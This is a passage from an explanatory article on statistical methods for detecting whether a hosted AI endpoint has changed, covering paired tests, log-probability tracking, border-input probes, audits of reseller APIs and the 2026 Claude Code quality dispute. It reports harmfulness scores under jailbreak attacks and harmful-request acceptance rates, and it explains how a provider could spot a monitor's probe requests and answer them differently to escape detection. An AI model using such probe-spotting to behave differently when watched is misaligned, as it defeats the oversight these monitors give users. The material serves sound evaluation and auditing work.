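That calculation treats the two runs as if they used different prompts. Since the tester sent the same 100 both times, it is usually better to compare the results prompt by prompt. McNemar's test does this by ignoring the prompts whose result stayed the same and counting how many changed in each direction. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use it in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to check whether making a model cheaper to run has reduced its accuracy.

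If the system has not changed between two runs, the answer to a prompt is as likely to go from harmless to harmful as the reverse. For example, a prompt with a 30 percent chance of drawing a harmful answer has a 21 percent chance (0.3 × 0.7) of changing in each direction. The prompts whose answers changed should therefore split between the two directions like tosses of a fair coin.

Suppose 9 prompts became harmful and 2 became harmless. The probability that 11 fair coin tosses give two or fewer heads is (1 + 11 + 55)/2¹¹, or about 3.3 percent. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split the other way gives a p-value of about 0.065. The table shows three ways to get the same overall rise from 12 to 19.

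| Became harmful | Became harmless | Harmful both times | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 11 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 2 | 10 | 0.065 |
| 14 | 7 | 5 | 0.19 |

The evidence for a change is weaker when more prompts move in both directions, because this shows that individual answers are less stable. A reader who sees only "12, then 19" can't tell which row applies, so testers should publish the result for each prompt.

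A p-value of 0.065 means that an unchanged system would produce a split at least this uneven about 6.5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that nothing changed. This result is weak evidence of a change and a good reason to run a larger test. Kübler and colleagues count only changes for the worse, which halves the p-value when the change is in that direction. A tester can fairly do the same only if they decide to before seeing the results.

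### More runs or more prompts?

Sending each prompt several times reduces the randomness in the answers, but it does not make the 100 prompts more representative. Miller separates the two sources of error. If V is the variance in the prompts' true rates, W is the average variance of repeated answers to one prompt, and the tester sends each of n prompts K times, then

SE = √((V + W/K)/n)

Sending each prompt K times reduces only the error from variation between answers to the same prompt (W/K), while adding prompts also reduces the error from variation between prompts (V). In Miller's example, the prompts' rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. With 100 prompts sent once each, the standard error is 5.0 points. Sending each prompt four times lowers it to 3.5, and more repeats can't bring it below 2.9. Sending 400 different prompts once each takes the same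 400 requests and lowers it to 2.5.

Repeats are more useful for finding out whether a system changed on a particular set of prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the example of HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem, the gap between two models must be about 11 points to be significant in an ordinary comparison. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to about 8 points, because hard problems tend to be hard for both models and most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

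Even so, the result may not extend to other prompts. If one system gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and neither ever changes an answer, repeating the test will always give the same 2-point gap. As Wang points out, a different 100 questions could easily reverse it.

### Related prompts

Like the rule of three, these formulas assume independent results. If the 100 prompts are 20 requests, each worded in five ways, and the system treats all five wordings alike, the standard error of a 12 percent rate is 7.3 percentage points instead of 3.2.

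The remedy is to treat each group of related prompts, called a cluster, as one unit when calculating the standard error. Miller applied this to DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Kaplan's test used six paraphrases of most questions, so its error estimates come from resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

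Clustering can also weaken the evidence from a promising McNemar result. If five of the nine newly harmful prompts were versions of one request, the nine changes would count as only five independent ones. Five changes in that direction against two in the other give a p-value of about 0.45.

### Testing every day

If a tester treats any p-value below 0.05 as a sign of change, about one comparison in twenty will raise a false alarm when nothing has changed. Kaplan checked this by sampling 40 unchanged model configurations twice each. On one set of questions, the 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

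Daily monitoring produces false alarms even if each test is sound. If each test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 independent daily tests is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. Tests built to detect a changed endpoint also produce false alarms this way if they run every day. Comparing every day's result with the same first run can also trigger alarms for weeks if the first score was unusually low.

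The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of planned comparisons. For 30 daily tests, each p-value would have to be below about 0.0017. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the month below 5 percent but makes real changes harder to detect. Alternatively, the tester can run a new test after each alarm and report a change only if that test also finds one. If both tests use the 0.05 threshold and are independent, the chance of a false report over 30 days is about 7 percent.

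Testing many topics or models at once also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Six models form 15 pairs, and Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues that rankings should account for all the comparisons together. A tester who keeps adding prompts until the p-value falls below 0.05 will also too often find a change when none has occurred. The tester should fix the number of prompts and the test dates in advance.

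### When a test finds no difference

A system may have changed even if a test found no significant difference. The interval from −3 to +17 points includes zero, but it also includes a rise of 15 points, which many users would consider serious. Small tests often miss changes of that size. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only shifts of at least 11 to 23 points, depending on the models compared.

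A tester can use an equivalence test to support a claim that little changed. Before seeing the results, the tester chooses a margin, which is the largest change that would not matter. The tester then usually calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference and declares the two versions equivalent if the whole interval falls inside the margin. The interval is 90 percent because the method combines two tests at the 5 percent level, one to rule out a rise beyond the margin and one to rule out a fall beyond it.

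Suppose the margin is 5 points in either direction. Even if both runs gave exactly 12 harmful answers out of 100, the test could not show equivalence, because the 90 percent interval for the difference would run from about −7.6 to +7.6 points when the runs are treated as independent. The tester would need about 725 prompts in each run to have an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence when both true rates are 12 percent. Pairing the prompts would usually reduce that number.

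The tester has to choose the margin in advance because almost any result would count as "no meaningful change" if the tester could widen the margin afterward. Kaplan uses 5 points as a reference but acknowledges that this figure was not fixed before the measurements.

An equivalence result also applies only to the configuration tested. Kaplan trained one copy of a Qwen model on correct medical advice and another on advice that was three-quarters harmful, then used the same questions to measure how often each copy turned down resources or access it did not need. With step-by-step reasoning on, the second copy turned them down 1.2 points less often, with a 95 percent interval from −3.2 to +1.4, well inside a 5-point equivalence margin. With reasoning off, it turned them down 30 points less often.

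## Can tests from outside detect that a hosted system has changed?

A tester who compares only the rates of harmful answers may need hundreds of prompts to notice a rise of seven percentage points. The text of the answers contains much more information than the rate. For example, two versions of a system might refuse equally often but word their refusals differently, and a tester who has kept the text can look for that difference.

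The basic test checks whether outputs from the endpoint under test and outputs from a reference could have come from the same probability distribution. If the weights are public, the tester can produce the reference outputs by running a copy of the model. For a closed model, the reference usually has to be output that the tester saved from the same endpoint before the change.

### Comparing two sets of answers

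*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) describes a version of this test that needs only text. The main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short Wikipedia passage. The researchers collected 250 answers each from the reference and the endpoint, an average of ten per prompt, with each answer up to 50 tokens long.

To compare two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then averages this count over three kinds of pairs: two reference answers (A), two endpoint answers (B), and one answer from each (C). The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

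A + B − 2C

If both sets come from the same distribution, mixed pairs should match as often as pairs from within a set, and the statistic should be close to zero. For example, if two reference answers match at 10 positions on average, two endpoint answers at 12, and a mixed pair at 8, the statistic is 10 + 12 − 2 × 8 = 6.

A permutation test shows whether 6 is unusually large. The tester pools the 500 answers, shuffles them into two new groups many times and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give 6 or more.

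The tester who sent each of 100 prompts to assistant-latest once on November 3 could not use this test, which needs at least two answers to the same prompt. Anyone who may later want to check for a change should therefore save several answers to each prompt.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4 percent across several alterations, including quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical mark to the text, but power varied widely. Many APIs return text without showing how the model divided it into tokens, so the tester has to compare characters, which is harder. In that setting, the test detected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B every time but an 8-bit copy only 7 percent of the time, barely above the 5 percent false-alarm rate. It always detected a replacement from another model family.

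Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on programming examples. After one pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time using only the Wikipedia passages. Training on one subject can therefore alter answers about another, so a monitor's prompts don't have to match the subject of the update.

### Reading the probabilities

Some APIs return the chosen token along with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These log-probabilities make small changes much easier to detect. If the probability of one token rises from 50 to 51 percent, a tester who sees only the chosen tokens would need about 39,000 answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. With log-probabilities, the tester could notice it within a few requests, as long as the probabilities are otherwise steady.

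Log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because batching and hardware differences affect the model's calculations. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that reduces this noise by averaging. Each request sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, depending on the provider. The test repeats this request several times in each of two periods and averages each token's log-probability within each period. The test statistic is the average size of the change between periods across all the tokens, and a permutation test gives the p-value.

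To measure sensitivity, the team made 58 altered copies of each of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, removing some of their weights or adding random noise to the weights. It rated each method by its AUC, the chance that the method gives a higher score to a comparison of the original with an altered copy than to a comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking had an overall AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing, and could reliably detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights far less.

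The main drawback is limited access to log-probabilities. Only 23 percent of the 710 endpoints that answered through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned them when asked.

### Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, B3IT, that achieves similar sensitivity from text alone. B3IT relies on border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

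A case with two tokens shows why these prompts are so sensitive. The model gives each token a score. If d is the first token's lead over the second and T is the temperature, the software chooses the first token with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When the tokens are tied, d is zero and the probability is 50 percent at any temperature. Suppose an update gives the first token a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises only to 50.25 percent, which is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995 percent, so the model goes from an even split to choosing the first token almost every time. Low temperature doesn't help with an ordinary prompt, because if the first token already leads by 1, the model will choose it almost every time both before and after the update.

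To find border inputs, B3IT sends each of thousands of very short prompts three times at temperature zero and keeps the ones that get more than one answer. In theory, exact ties almost never occur, but rounding and server noise make near-ties behave like ties. The team found at least one border input on 73 to 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how many prompts it tried and whether it paid for reasoning tokens.

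The simplest rule is to report a change whenever a token appears in one period but not in the other. When two tokens are equally likely and there are only three new answers, this rule would often report a change that hadn't happened, because an unchanged system gives the same token all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25 percent. Ten answers would reduce this to about 0.2 percent. The team used five border inputs with three answers each and averaged the shifts in the inputs' answer distributions. For its field monitor, the team also required a shift to last at least four days.

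### Access, cost and sensitivity

| | Model equality testing | Log-probability tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text, with several answers per prompt | Log-probabilities | Text, low temperature and at least one border input |
| Yearly cost at GPT-4.1 prices | $146 for 25 requests an hour | $0.14 for one request an hour | $2.20 for 15 requests an hour |
| AUC on small changes | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
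| Smallest change it detected well | Removal of half the weights | One step of fine-tuning, or removal of 0.1 percent of the weights | One step of fine-tuning (AUC 0.87) |
| False alarms | Set by the tester, usually at 5 percent | Set by the tester, but unknown for the field monitor | 25 percent for the simplest rule with one tied prompt and three answers, but unknown for the field monitor |

The B3IT figures come from a test on nine models and the other two columns from a test on five, so the small gap between 0.92 and 0.90 means little. The costs also cover different numbers of requests, but log-probability tracking and B3IT cost about the same per request. Both are cheap because each request is only a few tokens long.

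Model equality testing does worse here partly because it is designed for larger differences. It is still useful when the tester cares about particular tasks, because it can use any prompts and compare long answers. The tester can also replace the count of matching tokens with a score, such as whether an answer is correct. The test then checks only for a difference in accuracy, not in wording.

### What the monitors found

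In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of Meta's published weights at both full and 16-bit precision. They flagged eleven, including all of Perplexity's. Each audit cost at most a dollar. Together AI's endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses that co-author Liang is a co-founder of that company.

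These results show that a host's answers differed from the reference, but not that the host changed anything during the test. The log-probability monitor looked for changes over time by querying 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or slightly less than one per endpoint per year across all those monitored. Thirty-four of them affected open-weight models, but most of the monitored endpoints served such models. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which it followed for a combined total of almost seven years.

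The alarm was deliberately strict. The test statistic had to exceed its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and also pass a fixed minimum, so the monitor probably missed smaller changes. No provider supplied a record to check the 37 against, so it's hard to know how many were false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

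B3IT found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One of them matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which is good evidence that B3IT detects real changes. On January 29, 2026, the company had begun sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. A customer who never read the changelog could easily have missed the switch. Chauvin argues in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are acceptable if providers disclose them, so that users can check their own applications.

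*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a fixed set of prompts and 800 short requests for each check. It combines evidence from successive checks using a method designed for repeated testing, which reduces the false alarms that daily tests would otherwise produce. In laboratory trials, it detected a change of model, serving software or precision at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

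In the field, the monitor flagged DeepInfra's copy of Kimi-K2 at almost every check in November 2025 but never flagged the copy served by Moonshot, the model's developer. DeepInfra is unlikely to have replaced the model every few hours. Sending requests to a varying mix of machines or settings could produce the same pattern, and the endpoint would then have no single stable version to compare with.

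### Resellers of official models

Detecting a change is easier than identifying the model behind an endpoint. A fingerprinting tool called LLMmap tries to identify the model by sending specially chosen questions and finding the closest match to the answers in a database of known models.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Real Money, Fake Models* to audit "shadow" APIs, unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. The team found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, then tested eight models on each of three services, 24 endpoints in all. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three matched the right model but much less closely than the official API did.

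False alarms alone would not explain the 11 failures. In trials where the team knew the true model, LLMmap wrongly rejected 3 percent of honest endpoints. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints would be expected to fail by mistake. LLMmap also missed 5 percent of substitutions. Model equality testing, the team's second check, wrongly rejected 4.67 percent of honest endpoints and missed 18.67 percent of substitutions.

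The tool's names for the substitutes are less reliable. On two services, "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but its score on a difficult mathematics test fell only moderately. A model of that size would probably have done much worse. The matches were also poor, so GLM-4-9B may just have been the closest entry in the database. It is safer to conclude only that these endpoints did not answer like the official GPT-5.

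An endpoint can also pass the fingerprint check and still perform very differently from the official API. The endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services matched the right model, but each scored only about 37 percent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 83.82 percent on the official API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have misconfigured the model, cut off part of the input or altered the prompts.

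For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the result of the equality test depended on the prompts. The test found no difference on mathematics questions for any of the three services, but it found one for all three on two sets of harmful requests. The services also gave less harmful answers than Google's API did. In one attack designed to get around safeguards, the average harmfulness score was 0.90 on Google's API and about 0.67 or 0.68 on the services. The lower scores may reflect bad configuration rather than better protection, because the scoring counted only valid answers, and a badly configured system may give fewer of those. Under a different attack, GPT-5 mini's score was higher on one service than on the official API, at 0.04 compared with 0.02.

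The audit is strong evidence against using these resellers for research. It provides little evidence about how often official APIs change, because the team used those APIs as its reference.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, offer a cheaper way to check resellers. The auditor sends five questions 50 times each, all with a limited set of answers, such as a number or colour, and compares how often each answer appears with stored results from a trusted endpoint. In tests of four claimed models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method reached the right decision more than 99.5 percent of the time, and each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents.

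### Substitutions that output tests miss

A provider trying to save money unnoticed would choose a subtler substitute. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined several such substitutions in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found that tests based on output text often failed to detect them.

They first trained classifiers to distinguish four models' answers from those of their copies at 8-bit precision. Accuracy was around 50 percent, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores didn't help much either, as Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8. Model equality testing had less than 20 percent power to detect the 8-bit copies of the smaller models, consistent with the weak results Gao and colleagues reported for 8-bit copies when comparing characters.

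Mixing the original and the substitute makes detection harder still. For larger models, the equality test initially had more power, but its power fell to about the false-alarm rate when only 20 percent of the answers came from the 8-bit copy. This happens because the test's statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a squared distance. If a share q of the answers comes from the substitute, the statistic shrinks to q² times its full value, which is 4 percent when q is 20 percent.

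Cai and colleagues considered log-probabilities the strongest software-based evidence, but found that they also vary between serving programs and graphics cards. Log-probability tracking and B3IT have since made small changes much easier to detect. The 2025 results therefore no longer show that every subtle change is undetectable, but they still apply to a tester who has only a modest number of ordinary answers.

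A dishonest provider could also recognize the test. It could easily spot an account that sends the letter "x" every hour and keep answering those requests with the old model while everyone else gets the new one. Varying the prompts and accounts makes this harder but not impossible. Ordinary restrictions can also interfere with testing. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which blocked the cheapest form of log-probability tracking there.

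### Two routes to one Gemini model

The June 2026 LessWrong comparison of two routes to a Gemini model also measured safety directly. Its author sent the same 100 harmful requests under the name gemini-3.1-pro-preview through both OpenRouter and Google's own API at the same time. Eleven language models from different companies graded the answers. By their median ratings, 57 percent of the answers through OpenRouter were harmful, compared with 12 percent of those from Google.

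A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. On a stricter automatic measure, which counted only answers that explicitly accepted the request, 51 prompts were accepted only through OpenRouter and none only through Google. As a control, the author also sent the requests through OpenRouter twice. Those two runs disagreed on 18 prompts, nine in each direction, so the test software probably did not create the gap.

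OpenRouter reported a dated version, gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219. The acceptance rate under that identifier, on the stricter measure, was 57, 57, 35, 39 and then 19 percent over twelve days. Between the first two runs, 36 decisions changed but the total did not. If 36 decisions flip at random, the total typically moves by about 6 (the square root of 36), so random word choice is a poor explanation for a fall of 38.

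The study is limited to one alias, reached through one router, with one answer per prompt in each run. With only one run per date, the pattern of the decline is uncertain. The author later selected two Google backends through OpenRouter, which accepted 27 and 2 percent of the requests while reporting the same dated version. But the backend labels come from OpenRouter, and outsiders could not verify them or see what the router sent to Google. The router may have added instructions or changed a setting, so the same weights could have produced both results.

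The study therefore shows that a safety result obtained under one name, or even one dated identifier, can fail to hold on another route or in another week. It cannot show how common this is, or that Google changed the model.

### What a positive result means

A positive result from any of these tests is evidence that two output distributions differ on the prompts used, but it does not show which part of the served system is responsible. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged an endpoint run by Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. One of the 37 changes found by log-probability tracking was probably superficial, because the token names changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Miao and colleagues found that altering the system prompt or the settings could make an endpoint serving the right model fail their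 test.

The size of the statistic is also a poor guide to the effect on users. In Gao and colleagues' data on programming tasks, differences in the output distribution explained only about 39 percent of the variation in accuracy differences. A very sensitive monitor may flag a change in rounding that no user would notice. To find out whether safety changed, the tester has to grade answers to safety prompts from both periods. Finding the cause requires comparisons that change one component at a time.

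A monitor can fail to detect changes that matter for safety claims. For example, a monitor that sends only the letter "x" will not detect a new classifier that blocks requests about weapons, because its prompt never triggers the classifier. The weights could appear stable while the refusal rate rises by 20 points. The cheapest monitors are therefore most useful as alarms that signal when to rerun a safety evaluation, but testers should also rerun it on a regular schedule.

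The refusal rate was 81 percent in the March test and 88 percent in the April test. If such a monitor also detected a change, the results would support the claim "The endpoint's answers to a fixed set of prompts changed between March 28 and April 3, and the refusal rate was higher in the April test." They would not support "The provider retrained the model in April to make it safer", because the monitor did not measure what caused the change, which layer of the system changed, or the provider's motive.

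## Why does a real change in behaviour not show that the model was updated?

Suppose the monitor's alarm was correct and the endpoint's answers really did change in the first days of April. That change shows that the provider updated the model, meaning that it changed the weights, only if the measurements before and after are comparable and nothing else that shapes the answers changed between them. Outside testers can rarely confirm either condition.

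A real change in behaviour is still some evidence that the model was updated. Suppose that, before seeing any answers, a tester thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the weights changed that week, a 30 percent chance that only some other part of the served system changed, and a 60 percent chance that nothing changed. If either kind of change would produce the observed shift and an unchanged system would not, the shift raises the probability of new weights from 10 to 25 percent, but a change elsewhere in the system remains three times as likely, at 75 percent.

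### Four threats to a before-and-after comparison

Education researchers faced the same difficulty when they tested a class, changed the teaching and tested again. Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963) lists what besides the teaching could explain a difference between the two tests. Four of these explanations apply directly to AI systems: other events, changed instruments, regression to the mean and selection.

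On April 16, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. The same day, it added an instruction to keep answers short to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, this instruction lowered results on one evaluation by 3 percent for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. A developer whose code got worse on April 17 would naturally have blamed the new model. If they had switched back to Opus 4.6, the instruction would still have been in the prompt, and they might have decided that the old model had declined too.

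Changing the test can change a model's score more than most updates do. On April 12, BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark for made-up answers, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 percent accuracy and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened it. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026) reports that Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, replied that the first run had 6 tasks and the second had 30. On the six shared tasks, accuracy had fallen from 87.6 to 85.4 percent, and Calcraft attributed most of that drop to a single result that nobody had repeated. VentureBeat does not explain why it gives the first run's score as both 83.3 and 87.6 percent, but on either figure most of the 15-point drop came from the new tasks.

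Published scores can change too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI altered several benchmark results for GPT-6 Astra after posting them on September 3. Someone who compared an original figure with the revised page could have seen a higher score even if the model had not improved.

Regression to the mean occurs when someone picks a case because its result was extreme. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts to each of ten assistants, all of which give harmful answers 12 percent of the time. By chance, the worst of the ten will show about 17 percent on average. The tester reports that assistant to its provider, hears that a fix is in place and repeats the test. Even if the fix did nothing, the second test will show 12 percent on average, and the fix will appear to have worked.

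Complaints follow a similar pattern, because people post about a system after an unusually bad week. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes a wave of complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic said at the time that it had changed neither the model nor the software that ran it. After similar complaints in April 2024, which Anthropic had also denied, some users reported that performance had returned to normal. Either regression to the mean or a temporary fault that Anthropic failed to find would explain that recovery.

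Selection occurs when the two measurements include different kinds of cases. For example, in autumn 2025 users complained that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had got worse after the launch of the model gpt-5-codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the company investigated and found no single large cause. A growing share of sessions were long enough that Codex replaced the conversation with a summary, and accuracy falls with each summary. Users were also connecting more outside tools. A comparison of average sessions in September and October would therefore have compared different kinds of work.

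The investigation also found that older hardware performed slightly worse, and that a bug affecting fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Users who saw Korean in an English answer had noticed a real bug, but the bug could not account for a general decline.

### The Claude Code dispute of 2026

Claude Code drew similar complaints in early 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that some heavy users cancelled their subscriptions. On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip maker AMD, filed a public complaint on GitHub based on 6,852 session files, which contained 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, such as reading or editing a file. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives the same counts. The logs appear to be benvanik's own, and Claude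 Opus 4.6, the model under suspicion, wrote the text.

The clearest measure was the number of files Claude Code read per edit, which fell from 6.6 between January 30 and February 12 to 2.0 between March 8 and 23. Over the same periods, the share of edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 percent, and the user interrupted it about six times as often per tool call.

Laurenzo connected the decline to the model's reasoning text, which disappeared from the session files in stages between March 5 and 12. According to the analysis, this timing matched the loss of quality precisely. The proposed explanation is that the model was reasoning less and therefore edited files without studying them first. The amount of reasoning after the text disappeared was estimated from the length of a signature attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks where the text was still visible, signature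 length and reasoning length had a correlation of 0.97.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on Hacker News. He explained that the change Laurenzo had focused on hides reasoning from the interface but does not reduce it. He suggested that the missing text had skewed the analysis. He also named two changes that did affect reasoning. On February 9, when Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason, a mode called adaptive thinking. On March 3, it lowered the default reasoning effort to medium.

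The log data support Cherny's account of the display change. The estimated median length of a reasoning block was about 560 characters in the first days of March, when nearly all the text was still visible, and about 600 after all of it was hidden. If hiding the text had reduced the reasoning, the second figure should have been lower.

Cherny's suggestion about missing text is less convincing, because the median had already fallen from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, when every block was still readable. The lower effort setting can't explain that fall either, because it came afterwards. Of the changes he named, only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain it. The table sets the weekly figures from the logs beside the known changes.

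| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Change during the week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | none known (the logs begin on January 30) |
| February 2 | 6.3 | none known |
| February 9 | 5.2 | adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| February 16 | 2.8 | none known |
| February 23 | 3.2 | none known |
| March 2 | 2.5 | lower default effort; reasoning text starts to disappear |
| March 9 | 2.2 | all reasoning text hidden |
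| March 16 | 1.7 | none known |
| March 23 | 2.0 | bug starts deleting earlier reasoning |
| March 30 | 1.6 | none known (the logs end on April 1) |

The steepest fall, from 21.8 to 6.3, came before any of these changes. The 21.8 figure covers only three days, so it may mostly reflect what the developer was doing that weekend.

The baseline is weak in other ways too. Claude had deleted the developer's January logs, and judging from the percentages, the good period contained only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the bad one. The good period also includes days before February 9, so some of its sessions may have used the model that preceded Opus 4.6, and the tables do not separate sessions by model. If some sessions did use the earlier model, part of the decline followed a change of weights that Anthropic had announced.

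The developer's work also changed. In February, they ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In early March, they ran five to ten or more across ten projects, and requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. Agents working in parallel on unfamiliar projects might well read and edit differently. This change came too late to explain the fall in mid-February, but it makes the March figures hard to interpret.

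The developer wrote a script that catches phrases such as "good stopping point" and makes the agent continue. It fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but that difference mostly reflects how the script was made. The developer built it in response to the decline, adding each phrase after an incident. A count of zero from before the script existed does not show that the phrases were absent, unless somebody later ran the script over the older logs, which the analysis does not describe.

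Laurenzo's data therefore showed that Claude Code's logged behaviour changed substantially on these projects. Several measures changed together, and some, like reads per edit, do not depend on anyone's opinion of the code. The data did not show when quality fell for other users, or that the fall was connected to hiding the reasoning text. The idea that the model was reasoning less had more support, because Cherny confirmed two changes that could have had that effect.

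### Anthropic's explanation

In a postmortem published on April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products.

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
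| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic had lowered the effort because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. It announced the change in a dialog inside the product, so this was not a silent update. Yet one user told Cherny that they had learned of it only after losing about a day to bad output. (Cherny dates the change to March 3, a day earlier than the postmortem does.)

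The bug came from an attempt to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has access to its reasons for each edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the tool was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, the tool kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. The model continued working without its earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive.

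An evaluation that starts a fresh session for every task would never trigger this bug. Willison (2026) estimates in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he spends more time in sessions he has left idle than in new ones. A user like him and someone running such an evaluation could both have reported accurately on Claude Code in early April and reached opposite conclusions.

Anthropic's own tests missed these problems for weeks. At first, neither its evaluations nor its staff's daily use reproduced the complaints, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug from its engineers. The instruction to write briefly had also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the instruction's effect only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3 percent drop. Anthropic does not name that evaluation or give its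 size, so outsiders cannot judge how precise the figure is. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) calls it a 3 percent drop in quality, which is a broader claim than a drop on one evaluation.

The dates of Anthropic's three causes do not match Laurenzo's evidence, although InfoQ also finds that the symptoms she reported align closely with them. Laurenzo filed her complaint two weeks before Anthropic added the prompt instruction, and the caching bug overlaps with only the last week of the logs. The lower effort setting began on March 4, after the reads per edit had already fallen by more than half, so none of the three can explain the drop in February.

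Adaptive thinking remains a possible cause, though the postmortem does not mention it. In another Hacker News reply, Cherny described five transcripts from a different user, whose requests had all used high effort. The model had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning and suggested turning it off. One user reported a huge improvement from doing so, and the user whose transcripts he had read reported further bad results.

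The final account is Anthropic's own. The three causes it gives are credible because the company admits embarrassing mistakes and provides dates and version numbers that users can compare with their logs. Its statement that the API was unaffected is based on unpublished internal checks. Willison's conclusion that the models were not to blame and InfoQ's report both rely on the postmortem, so they do not independently confirm it.

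Finding the cause also does not reveal the motive. The session logs can't show why Anthropic lowered the effort setting. Users suspected that the company was saving money or moving computing power to its stronger Mythos model. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company denied that either Mythos or a shortage of computing power was the reason.

### Which layer was at fault?

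Users were also right that behaviour had changed in the four other well-known incidents below, but only one was caused by a change to the weights. The table is based on the providers' own explanations.

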